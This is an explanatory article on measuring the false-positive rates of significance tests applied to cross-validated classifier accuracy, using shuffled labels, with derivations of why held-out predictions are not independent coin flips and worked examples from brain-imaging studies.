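# False-positive rates of significance tests on cross-validated accuracy when labels are shuffled

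## Cross-validated accuracy, chance and the false-positive rate

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as brain scans into "patient" and "healthy control", after training on cases whose class the researchers already know. Its accuracy is the share of cases it sorts correctly. Because a classifier can memorise its training cases, only its accuracy on other cases is informative, but studies in medicine and neuroscience rarely have many cases to spare. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compiled 642 brain-imaging studies and found a median of 89 samples per study. With so little data, researchers usually use cross-validation, which lets them use every case for both training and testing. They then apply a significance test to judge whether the resulting accuracy could be due to chance.

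When scan and diagnosis are unrelated, such a test should give a significant result in at most 5% of studies, or whatever other rate the researchers chose. Anyone with a data set can check this by repeatedly shuffling the class labels among the cases, which destroys any real relation between scan and diagnosis, and counting how often the result is still significant.

### From 40 cases to one accuracy figure

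A study might have 20 patients and 20 controls. Each person contributes a label (patient or control) and a brain scan, reduced to a list of numbers called features. In 5-fold cross-validation, the researcher randomly divides the 40 people into five groups of eight, called folds, usually with four patients and four controls in each. The researcher trains a classifier on the 32 people in four of the folds, then uses it to label the eight people in the remaining fold, the test set. The researcher repeats this, training a new classifier from scratch each time, until every fold has been the test set once.

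Suppose the five classifiers get 5, 4, 6, 4 and 5 of their eight test cases right. The fold scores are then 62.5%, 50%, 75%, 50% and 62.5%. The classifiers label 24 of the 40 people correctly, so the reported accuracy is 60%.

That figure comes from five classifiers, any two of which shared 24 of their 32 training cases. Each person's data was used to train four of the classifiers and test the fifth. The fold scores are therefore correlated, a property known as fold dependence, which causes many of the problems with significance tests on cross-validated accuracy.

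A different random split would produce different folds and probably a different total, perhaps 22 or 25. To average out this variation, many researchers repeat the whole procedure several times, with a new random split each time. R repetitions of K folds yield K × R fold scores, so ten repetitions of the example yield 50, but the cohort is still 40 people. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer point out in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) that repetition shows how much a result depends on the split but adds no new patients. They treat repeated measurements the same way, so 600 snippets of brain-wave recording from 30 people count as 30 cases if the claim concerns new people.

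Leave-one-out cross-validation is the opposite extreme from using a few large folds, because it has as many folds as cases. With the 40 people here, it trains 40 classifiers, each on 39 people, and tests each one on the person left out. Each fold's accuracy is therefore either 0% or 100%. There is only one way to make the split, so splitting the data again doesn't change the result.

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that ten folds was the most common choice in its field and that the number of repetitions ranged from one (in 26 studies) to 100 (in six).

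### Why 60% may mean nothing

If the scans carry no information about the diagnosis, the classifier's long-run accuracy is 50%, but its accuracy in a single cohort of 40 people can differ from that by chance. If we treat the 40 guesses, for now, as tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting 24 or more right is 13.4%. So of every seven or eight laboratories that run this study on worthless features, one can expect to see an accuracy of 60% or better. With 200 cases, the chance of reaching 60% falls to about three in a thousand.

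In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) divided random noise arbitrarily into classes and trained standard classifiers on it. Accuracy sometimes reached 70% or more in small two-class data sets. The paper also tabulates the accuracy a study must exceed to be significant at the 5% level under the coin-toss model, which is 70% with 20 cases, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 and 53.6% with 500. With 40 cases, 62.5% is 25 correct labels. A fair coin gets at least that many right 7.7% of the time, so the study needs at least 26.

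The coin-toss model underestimates how much cross-validated accuracy varies. Varoquaux calculated that, with 100 tosses, the observed accuracy falls within about 7 percentage points of the true value 90% of the time. In cross-validation on real brain-imaging data, the error range was at least 10 points either side.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find, here that features and labels are unrelated. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, write it as p(x, y) = p(x)p(y), where x is the features and y is the label. In the example, this means that knowing someone's scan does not change the probability that the person is a patient. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 24 correct out of 40, the coin-toss model gives p = 0.134.

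Researchers call a result significant if its p-value is no larger than the nominal level, a cut-off fixed in advance and usually set at 5%. At the 5% level, a result of 26 correct labels is significant (p = 0.040), but a result of 24 is not.

The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is the share of data sets without a real effect for which the test gives a significant result. The nominal level is the rate the test is meant to have. A false-positive rate above the nominal level is inflated, and one below it is deflated, in which case the test is conservative. Small gaps between the two are unavoidable because the number of correct labels is always a whole number. With 40 labels, a cut-off of 26 correct gives a rate of 4.0% under the coin-toss model, and no cut-off gives exactly 5%.

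Large gaps come instead from false assumptions in the calculation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on every assumption used to calculate it, not only the null hypothesis. The p-value of 0.040 assumes 40 independent tosses. If cross-validated predictions do not behave like independent tosses, the p-value can be small even when the scans are worthless, or large even when they are useful.

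Power is the probability that the test reports significance when there is a real effect. With the same cut-off of 26 and the same coin-toss model, a classifier whose true accuracy is 70% reaches significance in about 81% of such studies, and one whose true accuracy is 60% does so in only 32%. Observing 60% accuracy in 40 people is therefore weak evidence for or against a real effect. Tests should be judged on power as well as false-positive rate, because a test that never reported significance would have a false-positive rate of zero.

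A p-value of 0.04 means that a classifier that was only guessing would do at least this well 4% of the time, not that there is a 4% chance the classifier is guessing. Similarly, the 5% level is how often significant results appear over many uses of the test when the null hypothesis is true. It is not the chance that a particular significant result is wrong, because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, every significant result is wrong if the null hypothesis is true. These confusions are common, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found them even among people with advanced statistical training.

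### Better than chance, or better than another model

An above-chance test checks whether a classifier is more accurate than guessing. Many studies instead test whether one model is more accurate than another, which requires a model-comparison test.

In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which the same algorithm learns to predict the course of dementia, once from blood markers and once from MRI scans. Because the algorithm is the same, a real difference in accuracy would mean one source holds more information about the disease.

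The null hypothesis depends on the question. For comparing two learning algorithms, Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, defined it as both algorithms having the same error rate on a randomly drawn new case after training on a randomly drawn training set of a given size. Two algorithms that are both right 80% of the time satisfy this null hypothesis, even though each does far better than the 50% expected by chance.

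Testing two models separately against chance therefore does not test whether one is more accurate than the other. If model A labels 26 of the 40 people correctly and model B labels 25, then under the coin-toss assumption A's accuracy is significantly above chance (p = 0.040) and B's is not (p = 0.077). But a difference of one person does not justify writing that A works and B does not.

A study of whether classifiers beat chance and whether they differ from each other should use a separate test for each question, as *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) does. It examines how well several image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numerical features, support the recognition of disease from slides of brain and spinal-cord tissue. The study uses permuted labels to test whether each encoder beats chance, and a t-test corrected for overlapping training sets to test the differences between encoders.

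### Two uses of shuffled labels

Label permutation means randomly reassigning the existing labels among the cases. In the example, there are still 20 "patient" and 20 "control" labels, and the 40 scans keep their noise, outliers and correlations between features. Shuffling removes only the link between scans and labels. Researchers use label permutation for two purposes that are easy to confuse because the shuffling looks the same in both.

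The first use of label shuffling is to audit a significance test. The auditor shuffles the labels, runs the complete study on the shuffled data, including the significance test, and records whether the result is significant. After 1,000 rounds, a test with a nominal level of 5% should have given about 50 significant results. If it gave 140, its false-positive rate is about 14%, well above the nominal level. The audit works for any test, including those used well beyond classification. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) audits a method for finding genes whose activity could stand in for a vaccine response. It shuffles the antibody measurements among the people within each study. The shuffled data contain only true negatives, so anything the method flags is a false positive.

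The null hypothesis of a model-comparison test is that two models are equally good, which includes pairs of good models. Shuffling every label covers only the case where both models are useless. To audit these tests, Zeng and colleagues therefore made two copies of each data set and independently shuffled the labels of the same fraction of cases in each, with fractions from 10% to 100%. The models trained on the two copies differ but have the same expected accuracy.

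The second use of shuffled labels is within a single significance test, the permutation test. Suppose a researcher wants a p-value for one real result, 24 correct out of 40. The researcher builds a null distribution (the spread of accuracies to expect when labels and features are unrelated) by shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole cross-validation, recording the accuracy, and repeating this, say, 999 times. This replaces the null distribution based on coin tosses. If 170 of the shuffled runs reach 24 or more, the p-value is (170 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.171, where the added 1s count the real labelling. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this as a test of whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data, and notes its extensive use in computational biology.

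An audit produces a false-positive rate for a test, while a permutation test produces a p-value for one result. An auditor can also audit a permutation test, with one layer of shuffling inside the other, though the amount of computation grows quickly. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, did this on 1,000 random data sets of 100 cases each, with leave-one-out cross-validation and 999 shuffles per test. This required about fifty million classifications, even though they skipped the test whenever the accuracy was 50% or lower.

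### The tests and the design choices

Most studies use a test from one of three families:

- The binomial test treats each held-out prediction as an independent coin flip and asks how often fair flips would give at least as many correct answers, an assumption that cross-validation breaks.
- T-tests on fold scores treat the scores as separate measurements and ask whether their average lies further from 50%, or the average difference between two models further from zero, than their scatter would explain.
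- The permutation test compares the observed accuracy with accuracies from the same procedure rerun on shuffled labels, and is valid as long as every allowed reordering of the labels is equally probable when there is no real effect.

Researchers still commonly use the first two. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a study of brain–computer interfaces, compares most of its accuracies against binomial thresholds. *Comparison of classification models for adolescent’s emotional and behavioral problems* uses a paired t-test on the ten error rates from 10-fold cross-validation to compare its models.

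How far a test's false-positive rate strays from 5% depends on the test's family and on three design choices: the cohort size, the number of folds and the number of repetitions. Simulation studies vary these choices. Combrisson and Jerbi used 20 to 500 cases, with 5 folds, 10 folds or leave-one-out and with 1, 5 or 20 repetitions. Noirhomme and colleagues used 30, 50 or 100 cases and included 2-fold cross-validation, where each classifier trains on only half the cohort. Researchers often have little control over cohort size, because patients are scarce and scans are expensive, but changing the number of folds or repetitions takes only computing time.

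## How to measure a test's false-positive rate with shuffled labels

An audit has to use the same kind of data, classifier and cross-validation design as the study it is meant to check. For an above-chance test, the audit has six steps:

1. Fix the whole analysis in advance, including feature selection, classifier settings, the number of folds and repetitions, the significance test and its nominal level. Fix the number of shuffles too.
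2. Shuffle the labels among the cases.
3. Run the complete cross-validation on the shuffled labels, starting with a new division into folds.
4. Run the significance test, save the p-value and record whether it is at or below 0.05.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, with a new shuffle each time.
6. Report the share of shuffles that gave a significant result, with a 95% confidence interval.

Model-comparison tests need a different audit, such as the one in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), which compares each algorithm with itself.

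The audit measures the false-positive rate of only the steps it repeats on each shuffle. If a researcher tried ten classifiers on the real data and reported the best one, the audit has to try all ten on every shuffle and keep the best each time. Running only the reported classifier would measure the error rate of a different procedure. Varoquaux ran many variants of one analysis, with different classifiers, feature selection and smoothing, on real brain scans after inverting the labels in every second session. The expected accuracy was 50% for every variant, so any variant that scored well did so by luck.

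Choices a researcher made during development, after seeing earlier results, are harder to include in the shuffling loop. Alve (2026) points out in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* that permutation cannot correct for these choices afterwards, and that only preregistration or a new cohort can address them.

Step 3 uses new folds because most studies balance the classes within each fold, and shuffling the labels destroys that balance. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) describes making new folds after each permutation as standard practice in neuroimaging.

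### One real cohort or fresh noise

An auditor can shuffle the labels of one real cohort, or generate a new cohort of random numbers for every round.

Shuffling a real cohort's labels leaves its scans unchanged, so the measured false-positive rate applies directly to that study. But every round uses the same 40 people, so a rate of 5% on their scans does not guarantee 5% on scans from another hospital, even with more shuffles.

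Simulating new random data for each run varies the participants as well as the labels, and allows any cohort size. Noirhomme and colleagues checked their tests this way. The measured false-positive rate then applies to data from the noise generator, which may not resemble real scans. Simulated features usually follow a normal distribution, while real ones have outliers and odd correlations.

A middle way is to split a single group of real people at random. Jiménez-Mesa, Ramírez and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging*, using only the healthy controls from Alzheimer's databases. The scans were real, but any difference between the two groups was due to chance. Someone measuring the rate with a large archive could also draw a different 40 people for each round.

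### Which labels to shuffle

Shuffling keeps the class counts fixed, at 20 patients and 20 controls in the running example. Flipping a coin for each person's label instead gives equal classes only 12.5% of the time. In 27% of cohorts labeled by coin flips, the larger class has at least 24 of the 40 people, so a classifier that always guesses that class scores 60% or more without using the scans. If the study recruited 20 people of each kind, the audit should keep those numbers, but coin flips are suitable if the study left the class counts to chance.

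The same goes for anything else that the design balanced. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend running the unchanged analysis on null data and on the design itself, which can catch problems like the following. A volunteer sees stimuli A and B once in each of four scanning runs, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose the brain signal depends only on order, and is 10 for the first stimulus and 20 for the second. Cross-validation leaves out one run at a time. If A came first in the left-out run, it came first in only one of the three training runs, so the classifier learns that A usually has the higher signal and gets both left-out trials wrong. The reverse happens when B came first in the left-out run, so the accuracy is 0% in every fold.

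An auditor who flipped a coin for the order in each run could easily miss this problem. There are 16 possible sets of orders. The two with the same order in every run give 100% accuracy, the eight with a three-to-one split give 75%, and the six balanced ones give 0%. The average is exactly 50%, so nothing looks wrong. The auditor would see the problem clearly only by testing just the balanced orders, which are the only ones this experiment could have used.

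When each person contributes several samples, the auditor should shuffle labels between people rather than between samples. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reassigns one diagnosis per participant and copies it to all of that participant's brain-wave samples. Shuffling labels between samples would give the same person both diagnoses, which never happens in the real data.

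Alve simulated cohorts of 20, 40 and 80 people, each with 8 to 30 stretches of sensor data, and no relation between the data and a person's label. A test that treated every stretch as an independent case gave a significant result in 70–80% of these data sets, and adding people did not lower that rate. If the audit had labelled each stretch separately, the same test would probably have seemed valid. If the cases come from several hospitals or families, the auditor may also have to shuffle labels within those groups.

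### How many shuffles

The observed false-positive rate is an estimate of the true rate, p. If the auditor runs N shuffles, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). The table gives this standard error for a true rate of 5%, and the 95% confidence interval an auditor would report after finding 7% of shuffles significant.

| Shuffles | Standard error at a true 5% | 95% interval around an observed 7% |
|---|---|---|
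| 100 | 2.2 points | 2.9% to 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 5.5% to 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 6.5% to 7.5% |

These intervals come from the binomial distribution, which is valid here because the auditor draws each shuffle independently. It would not be valid for cross-validated predictions, since those are not independent of one another.

Suppose 70 of 1,000 shuffles come out significant. A test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would give 50 on average, with a standard error of 6.9, so 70 is 2.9 standard errors above the average. It would give 70 or more in only about 0.35% of audits, and the confidence interval for the measured rate excludes 5%. The test's false-positive rate is therefore inflated, though not by much, at about seven per hundred null studies instead of five. Seven significant results in only 100 shuffles would not be good evidence of inflation, because a test with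 a true rate of 5% gives seven or more 23% of the time.

To check a method for comparing language models, *Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled the models' scores within each question, 200 times for each of four sets of questions. The false-positive rates were 5.0%, 6.0%, 6.5% and 7.0%, which the paper correctly calls consistent with 5%. But with only 200 shuffles per set, the 95% interval around 7.0% (14 of 200) runs from 3.9% to 11.5%, so a true rate of 10% would also fit. Alve had only 40 to 60 simulated data sets per setting, and the interval around one observed rate of 10% runs from 3% to 24%. That is enough data to reject a test with a false-positive rate of 70% but not to distinguish 5% from 8%, so Alve relies on the ranking of the tests rather than the exact rates.

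A low count of rejections is also informative. In 2013, *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reported a binomial test that rejected none of 1,000 null data sets, so the test's true false-positive rate in that setting is below about 0.4%.

The auditor can choose N by solving the formula for it. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) does this for a standard error of half a percentage point and gets 1,900 repetitions. Of the published simulation studies it reviewed, 87 reported their number of repetitions, and only four of those gave a reason for it. N should not change once the results are in, because an auditor who keeps adding repetitions until the rate looks right is likely to get a rate that does. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) set its numbers from a pilot run and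 did not change them afterwards.

### The cost of auditing a permutation test

A binomial test or t-test adds almost no computing time to the cross-validation. With 5 folds and no repetitions, 1,000 shuffles require training 5,000 classifiers, which takes about eight minutes at a tenth of a second each. A permutation test with 999 permutations reruns the cross-validation 999 more times for every shuffle, which raises the total to five million classifiers and nearly six days.

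Rosenblatt and colleagues ran a nested audit of this kind on 1,000 simulated data sets of 40 cases each. With 4 folds and 300 permutations per test, this took about 1.2 million trainings for each cross-validated classifier. Every test had a false-positive rate below 5%. They explain that permutation tests on accuracy are conservative because accuracy takes few values, about 40 here, which makes ties common.

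There are several ways to cut the cost:

- **Stop early.** With 999 permutations, the p-value cannot be 0.05 or less once 50 permuted runs have matched the observed accuracy. The auditor can stop there and record "not significant". For a sound test this needs about 200 permutations per shuffle on average, and every verdict stays the same. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) studies stopping rules in general.
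- **Use fewer permutations.** Alve used 99. A valid test keeps its 5% rate with 99 permutations, or even with 19, although it loses some power.
- **Use a linear model.** In some linear models the held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) computes that matrix once, after which each permutation costs a single multiplication. The folds must not depend on the labels, and the trick fails for logistic regression.
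- **Pool the permutations.** The auditor runs only one permutation per shuffle, collects all 1,000 permuted accuracies and compares every observed accuracy with this common pool. The example then needs 10,000 trainings, or about 17 minutes.

Pooling comes from work on the bootstrap, a related method that resamples cases instead of shuffling labels. Davidson and MacKinnon (2006), in *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Tests with the Fast Double Bootstrap*, proposed ways to estimate a bootstrap test's error rate without running the full test each time. Giacomini, Politis and White (2013), in *A warp-speed method for conducting Monte Carlo experiments involving bootstrap estimators*, supplied formal results. Support for pooling with permutations is so far empirical. *Consistent Distribution Free Affine Invariant Tests* (2024) compared pooling with full permutation tests on 1,000 simulated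 data sets, using a test of whether a set of signals is a mixture of independent sources. The rates were 5.4% with pooling and 5.7% without, and the two methods gave different verdicts for 1.5% of data sets. Pooling seems good enough for estimating a rate, but someone who finds a borderline result should confirm it with a full audit.

Ranking error rates from shuffled data among themselves cannot show whether a test produces too many false positives. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues ranked each of 1,000 such error rates among the same 1,000 and counted how many had a p-value of 0.05 or less. At most 50 can, whatever the classifier or the data, and ties lower the number further. Their false-positive rates of 3.3% to 4.8% are therefore no evidence that the test works. Pooling avoids this problem because each shuffle yields two separate numbers, the accuracy that the study would report and the accuracy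 from one of the test's own permutations. If those permutations skip a step, such as feature selection, the two sets of numbers differ and the audit can detect it.

### Reading the whole histogram

Besides the share of p-values at or below 0.05, the audit gives their whole distribution. If the null hypothesis is true and the test's assumptions hold, the p-values are spread about evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of 1,000 of them in 20 equal-width bars should have about 50 in each bar.

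*p-Value Histograms* (Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert, 2018) shows how to tell whether a histogram of p-values is more uneven than chance would produce. With 1,000 p-values in 20 bars, more than 62 in the leftmost bar is a significant excess at the 5% level. Checking all 20 bars requires a stricter limit of about 70 per bar. In the gene studies for which the paper was written, correlated genes can produce a bump even if the test is sound, but independent shuffles do not have that problem.

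The shape of the histogram helps to explain what is wrong. For a one-sided test of whether accuracy is above 50%, tall bars at both ends mean the accuracies vary more than the test assumes, and a hump in the middle means they vary less. A slope rising to the right means the accuracies tend to fall below 50%.

In small cohorts, the histogram of p-values is uneven even when the test is valid. With 40 cases, the binomial test gives p = 0.437 for 21 correct labels and p = 0.318 for 22, so the bar from 0.35 to 0.40 is always empty. It is better to check that, for each p-value that can occur, the test gives that value or less in no more than the matching share of shuffles. For example, a valid test gives p = 0.318 or less in no more than 31.8% of shuffles.

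A test can have the correct false-positive rate at the 5% level but too high a rate at stricter levels. Suppose a test assumes that null accuracies follow a normal curve centred on 50%, but the actual curve is 1.5 times as wide and its centre is lower by 0.82 of the assumed standard deviation. The two errors cancel at the 5% level, giving a false-positive rate of 5%. The rate is 1.8% at the 1% level and almost 0.5% at the 0.1% level, nearly five times the nominal rate. This matters when researchers use a stricter level because they are testing many brain regions at once. Checking the 1% level also takes more shuffles, about 5,200 for the same relative precision that 1,000 give at 5%.

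### An audit of three tests

Researchers can repeat the audit with different settings to find out which choices affect the error rate. Ali and Olivetti did this in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis* (2016) for the binomial test, the permutation test and a binomial confidence interval. With the interval, a result counts as significant if the interval excludes chance accuracy. For each setting, they drew 1,000 data sets of 10 to 100 cases, with equal class sizes and 5 to 300 normally distributed features. They gave both classes the same distribution to measure false positives, then moved the classes apart to measure missed effects.

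In small cohorts, the binomial test had a false-positive rate above its nominal 5%. It also missed fewer real effects than the permutation test, but that isn't really an advantage, since any test finds more effects if its threshold is too lenient. The paper is less clear about confidence intervals. It reports in one place that the binomial assumption inflates their false-positive rate, and in another that the rate is similar to the permutation test's.

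Ali and Olivetti also varied the number of folds from 2 to 16, using 40 cases and 200 features. More folds led to fewer missed effects but more false positives. They attribute the drop in missed effects to larger training sets, which make the classifiers more stable, but they do not explain the rise in false positives. Using classifiers with fewer settings to tune also led to fewer missed effects and slightly more false positives.

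The paper presents its rates only as curves. Each point is based on 1,000 data sets, so a gap of less than about two percentage points between two settings could be due to chance. Ali and Olivetti treat the results as qualitative because their simulated data only loosely resemble brain scans, but they saw the same pattern across many settings, including with few features.

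## Why held-out predictions on shuffled labels are not independent coin flips

No classifier can do better than guess on shuffled labels, but 40 held-out predictions should still not be treated as 40 tosses of a fair coin, according to course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Cross-validated accuracy has no upward bias under the null hypothesis, but its variance differs from that of coin tosses. A short calculation shows where the difference comes from and why the variance can be either larger or smaller.

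### How two predictions come to depend on each other

Suppose the features are fixed and each label yᵢ is an independent fair coin flip, with +1 for a patient and −1 for a control. (Real shuffling keeps the class counts fixed, which mostly shifts the centre of the distribution, as discussed below.) The researcher chooses the folds without looking at the labels. Let fᵢ, also +1 or −1, be the held-out prediction for person i. The product sᵢ = yᵢfᵢ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, so the number of correct predictions among n people is (n + Σsᵢ)/2.

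Since fᵢ comes from a classifier that never saw yᵢ, each sᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the number correct is therefore

¼ (n + the sum of Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j).

If every covariance were zero, this would be n/4, the binomial variance.

For two people in the same fold, the covariance is zero. The same classifier predicts both labels and was trained on neither, so the labels are independent fair coin flips whatever it predicts. The number of correct predictions within one fold is therefore exactly binomial, and the coin-flip model is right for a study with a single training set and a single test set.

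Two people in different folds each help to train the classifier that tests the other. To see what this does, write the prediction for i as fᵢ = aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼyⱼ, where bᵢⱼ is half the change in the prediction for i when j's label goes from −1 to +1. It is 0 if j's label makes no difference, +1 if the prediction follows j's label and −1 if it moves the opposite way. Both aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ may depend on other people's labels, but not on yᵢ or yⱼ. Then

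sᵢsⱼ = yᵢyⱼ (aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼyⱼ)(aⱼᵢ + bⱼᵢyᵢ).

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Three of them still contain yᵢ, yⱼ or both, and average to zero. In the fourth, each label appears twice and cancels, because yᵢ² = yⱼ² = 1. What remains is

Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[bᵢⱼbⱼᵢ].

So each person's label has to influence the other's prediction. Suppose two people have nearly identical scans, and each one's label decides the prediction for the other. If their labels match, both predictions are right, and if their labels differ, both are wrong. The number of correct predictions is therefore 0 or 2 with equal probability, giving a variance of 1, compared with ½ for two independent coin flips. If each prediction is instead the opposite of the other person's label, the two predictions are still right or wrong together.

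With many classifiers, the two influences always have the same sign. For example, a simple linear classifier measures how alike two cases are by xᵢ·xⱼ, the sum of the products of their features. It predicts the label of case i as the sign of Σyₖ(xᵢ·xₖ) over the training cases k. Both bᵢⱼ and bⱼᵢ are then either 0 or have the sign of xᵢ·xⱼ, so no covariance can be negative. The accuracy from one run of cross-validation with this classifier therefore varies at least as much as it would if the predictions were independent coin tosses. This is not guaranteed for every classifier, and influences of opposite sign would make the distribution narrower.

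### A classifier that copies the nearest case

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each case the label of the most similar training case. Under leave-one-out, bᵢⱼ is 1 if j is i's nearest neighbour and 0 otherwise, so the covariance is 1 for two cases that are each other's nearest neighbour and 0 for all other pairs. If a share q of the cases belong to such mutual pairs, the variance of the number correct is

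(n/4)(1 + q).

The value of q depends on geometry. If a case's nearest neighbour is at distance r, the two are mutual nearest neighbours when no third case lies within r of either. For points in a plane, *Detection of Gauss-Markov Random Fields with Nearest-Neighbor Dependency* (2007) expresses this condition using two circles of radius r, one centred on each point, whose union contains no other point. For randomly scattered points, q is the area of one circle divided by the area of the union, which is π/(4π/3 + √3/2), or about 0.62. On a line, the circles become intervals of length 2r with a union of length 3r, so q is 2/3. Bahadır and Ceyhan (2016), in *On the Number of Reflexive and Shared Nearest Neighbor Pairs*, prove that n points placed uniformly at random on an interval have exactly n/3 mutual pairs on average, for any n of at least 3.

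Adding features lowers q, but not by much. *Analytical calculation of neighborhood order probabilities for high dimensional Poissonic processes* uses the limit of infinitely many dimensions as a simplified model. In that limit, the distances between points are independent and q is about one half. The variance is therefore between 1.5 and 1.67 times the binomial variance.

For this classifier, one can also work out the whole distribution of the number of correct predictions. If each case is linked to its nearest neighbour, every connected group of cases contains exactly one mutual pair, as Bahadır and Ceyhan note. Counting the two links in a mutual pair as one, the links form no loops, so whether the labels at the two ends match is an independent coin toss for each link. With 100 cases on a line and 33 mutual pairs, there are 67 links. Each of the 33 links within mutual pairs determines whether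 two predictions are correct, and each of the other 34 determines whether one is. The number of correct predictions is therefore the total from 67 coin tosses, 33 of which count double, and its variance is 41.5, compared with 25 for 100 independent tosses.

With 100 cases, the binomial test at the 5% level requires at least 59 correct predictions. Fair coins reach that number 4.4% of the time, and the nearest-neighbour classifier reaches it about 9% of the time. For the study of 40 people, the test requires at least 26, which fair coins reach 4.0% of the time and the classifier again about 9%. A larger cohort doesn't lower the false-positive rate, because q stays the same. For points on a line, the rate approaches 10% as n grows.

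### What repetition does

Repeating cross-validation with new splits narrows the distribution. Let f̄ᵢ be the average of the predictions for person i over all repetitions, and b̄ᵢⱼ the average influence of j's label on them, counting zero when i and j share a fold. The algebra is the same as before, and the variance of the average number correct is

¼ (ΣE[f̄ᵢ²] + the sum of E[b̄ᵢⱼb̄ⱼᵢ] over all ordered pairs i ≠ j).

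In a single run every fᵢ² equals 1, so the first sum is n. But if person i is classified as "patient" in some repetitions and "control" in others, f̄ᵢ is closer to zero and the first sum shrinks. The second sum usually shrinks too, because each person's data helps train the model that classifies the other only in repetitions that put them in different folds.

Leave-one-out has only one possible split, so nothing offsets the mutual influence and the distribution is wider than the binomial. In 2-fold cross-validation, each training set is missing half the cohort, so the predictions for one person vary a great deal from split to split. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, a person's nearest neighbour is in the training half about half the time. The prediction uses the second nearest about a quarter of the time, the third nearest about an eighth of the time, and so on. After many repetitions,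 the average of f̄ᵢ² is about ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. The mutual influences can add at most another 1/3, so the variance is at most about two thirds of the binomial variance.

The linear classifier gives similar results. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and far outnumber the cases. With m training cases, one label rarely decides a prediction. For two cases in different folds, the probability that each one's label decides the other's prediction is about 2/(πm). But each case has m others outside its own fold, so these small covariances add up to about 2/π, or 0.64, for any m. One run therefore has about 1.64 times the binomial variance, whatever the number of folds.

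With unlimited repetitions, the number of folds does matter. Two training sets that both leave out person i share a fraction p = (K − 1)/K of their cases. For two normally distributed totals with correlation p, the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin p, which replaces the 1 in the first sum. The mutual influences fall to 2p/π, so the ratio of the accuracy's variance to the binomial variance becomes (2/π)(p + arcsin p). The table gives this ratio and, using a normal approximation, the false-positive rate it implies for 100 cases when 59% accuracy counts as significant.

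| Design | Variance ratio, one run | Variance ratio, unlimited repetitions | False-positive rate, one run | False-positive rate, unlimited repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.64 | 0.65 | 9% | 1.3% |
| 5-fold | 1.64 | 1.10 | 9% | 4.3% |
| 10-fold | 1.64 | 1.29 | 9% | 5.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 1.64 | no new splits possible | 9% | no new splits possible |

With R repetitions, the variance is the value for unlimited repetitions plus 1/R of the gap between that value and the variance of a single run. For 2-fold cross-validation, three repetitions bring it just below the binomial variance. With 5 or 10 folds it stays above the binomial variance however many repetitions are run, though with 5 folds it comes close. A researcher who repeats 5-fold cross-validation many times with a classifier like this one would therefore get about the right false-positive rate from the binomial test,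 because the test ignores both the excess variance of a single run and the reduction from repetition, and these two errors happen to cancel.

The example does not explain why Ali and Olivetti measured more false positives with more folds, because in the example one run has the same variance for any number of folds.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* measured how much repeated random splits help on data with a real signal, using 20% of the cases for testing in each split. It expressed the benefit as a "sample gain", the number of times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give an equally precise estimate. After 200 splits of simulated data, the gain ranged from about 5 for ridge regression, a linear method, to about 15 for a method called random features. On real data it reached about 11 after only 20 splits. An approximation that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 implies a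 maximum gain of 5 for this test fraction, so it can greatly understate the benefit of repetition.

Gains that large may not carry over to shuffled labels. For the linear classifier above, a single split of 100 cases tests only 20 of them, so the variance is five times the binomial variance for 100 cases. Unlimited splits with the same training size lower it to 1.10 times the binomial variance, a reduction by a factor of about 4.5. The comparison with the study's gains is fair because the study measured only the error in estimating each trained classifier's accuracy and excluded real differences in accuracy between classifiers, which do not exist on shuffled labels.

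### The general variance formula on pure noise

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, published an exact formula in November for the variance of a cross-validated estimate. It covers any classifier that ignores the order of its training cases, and holds with or without a real effect. The formula is a series, in which the first-order terms describe the effects of single cases and the later terms describe the joint effects of two or more. For K-fold cross-validation the first-order part is

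(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n.

For accuracy, σ_V² measures how much the chance of a correct prediction varies across test cases. σ_T² measures how much a single training case changes the classifier's expected accuracy, and γ₀ is the covariance between a case's effect when it is tested and its effect when it is used for training.

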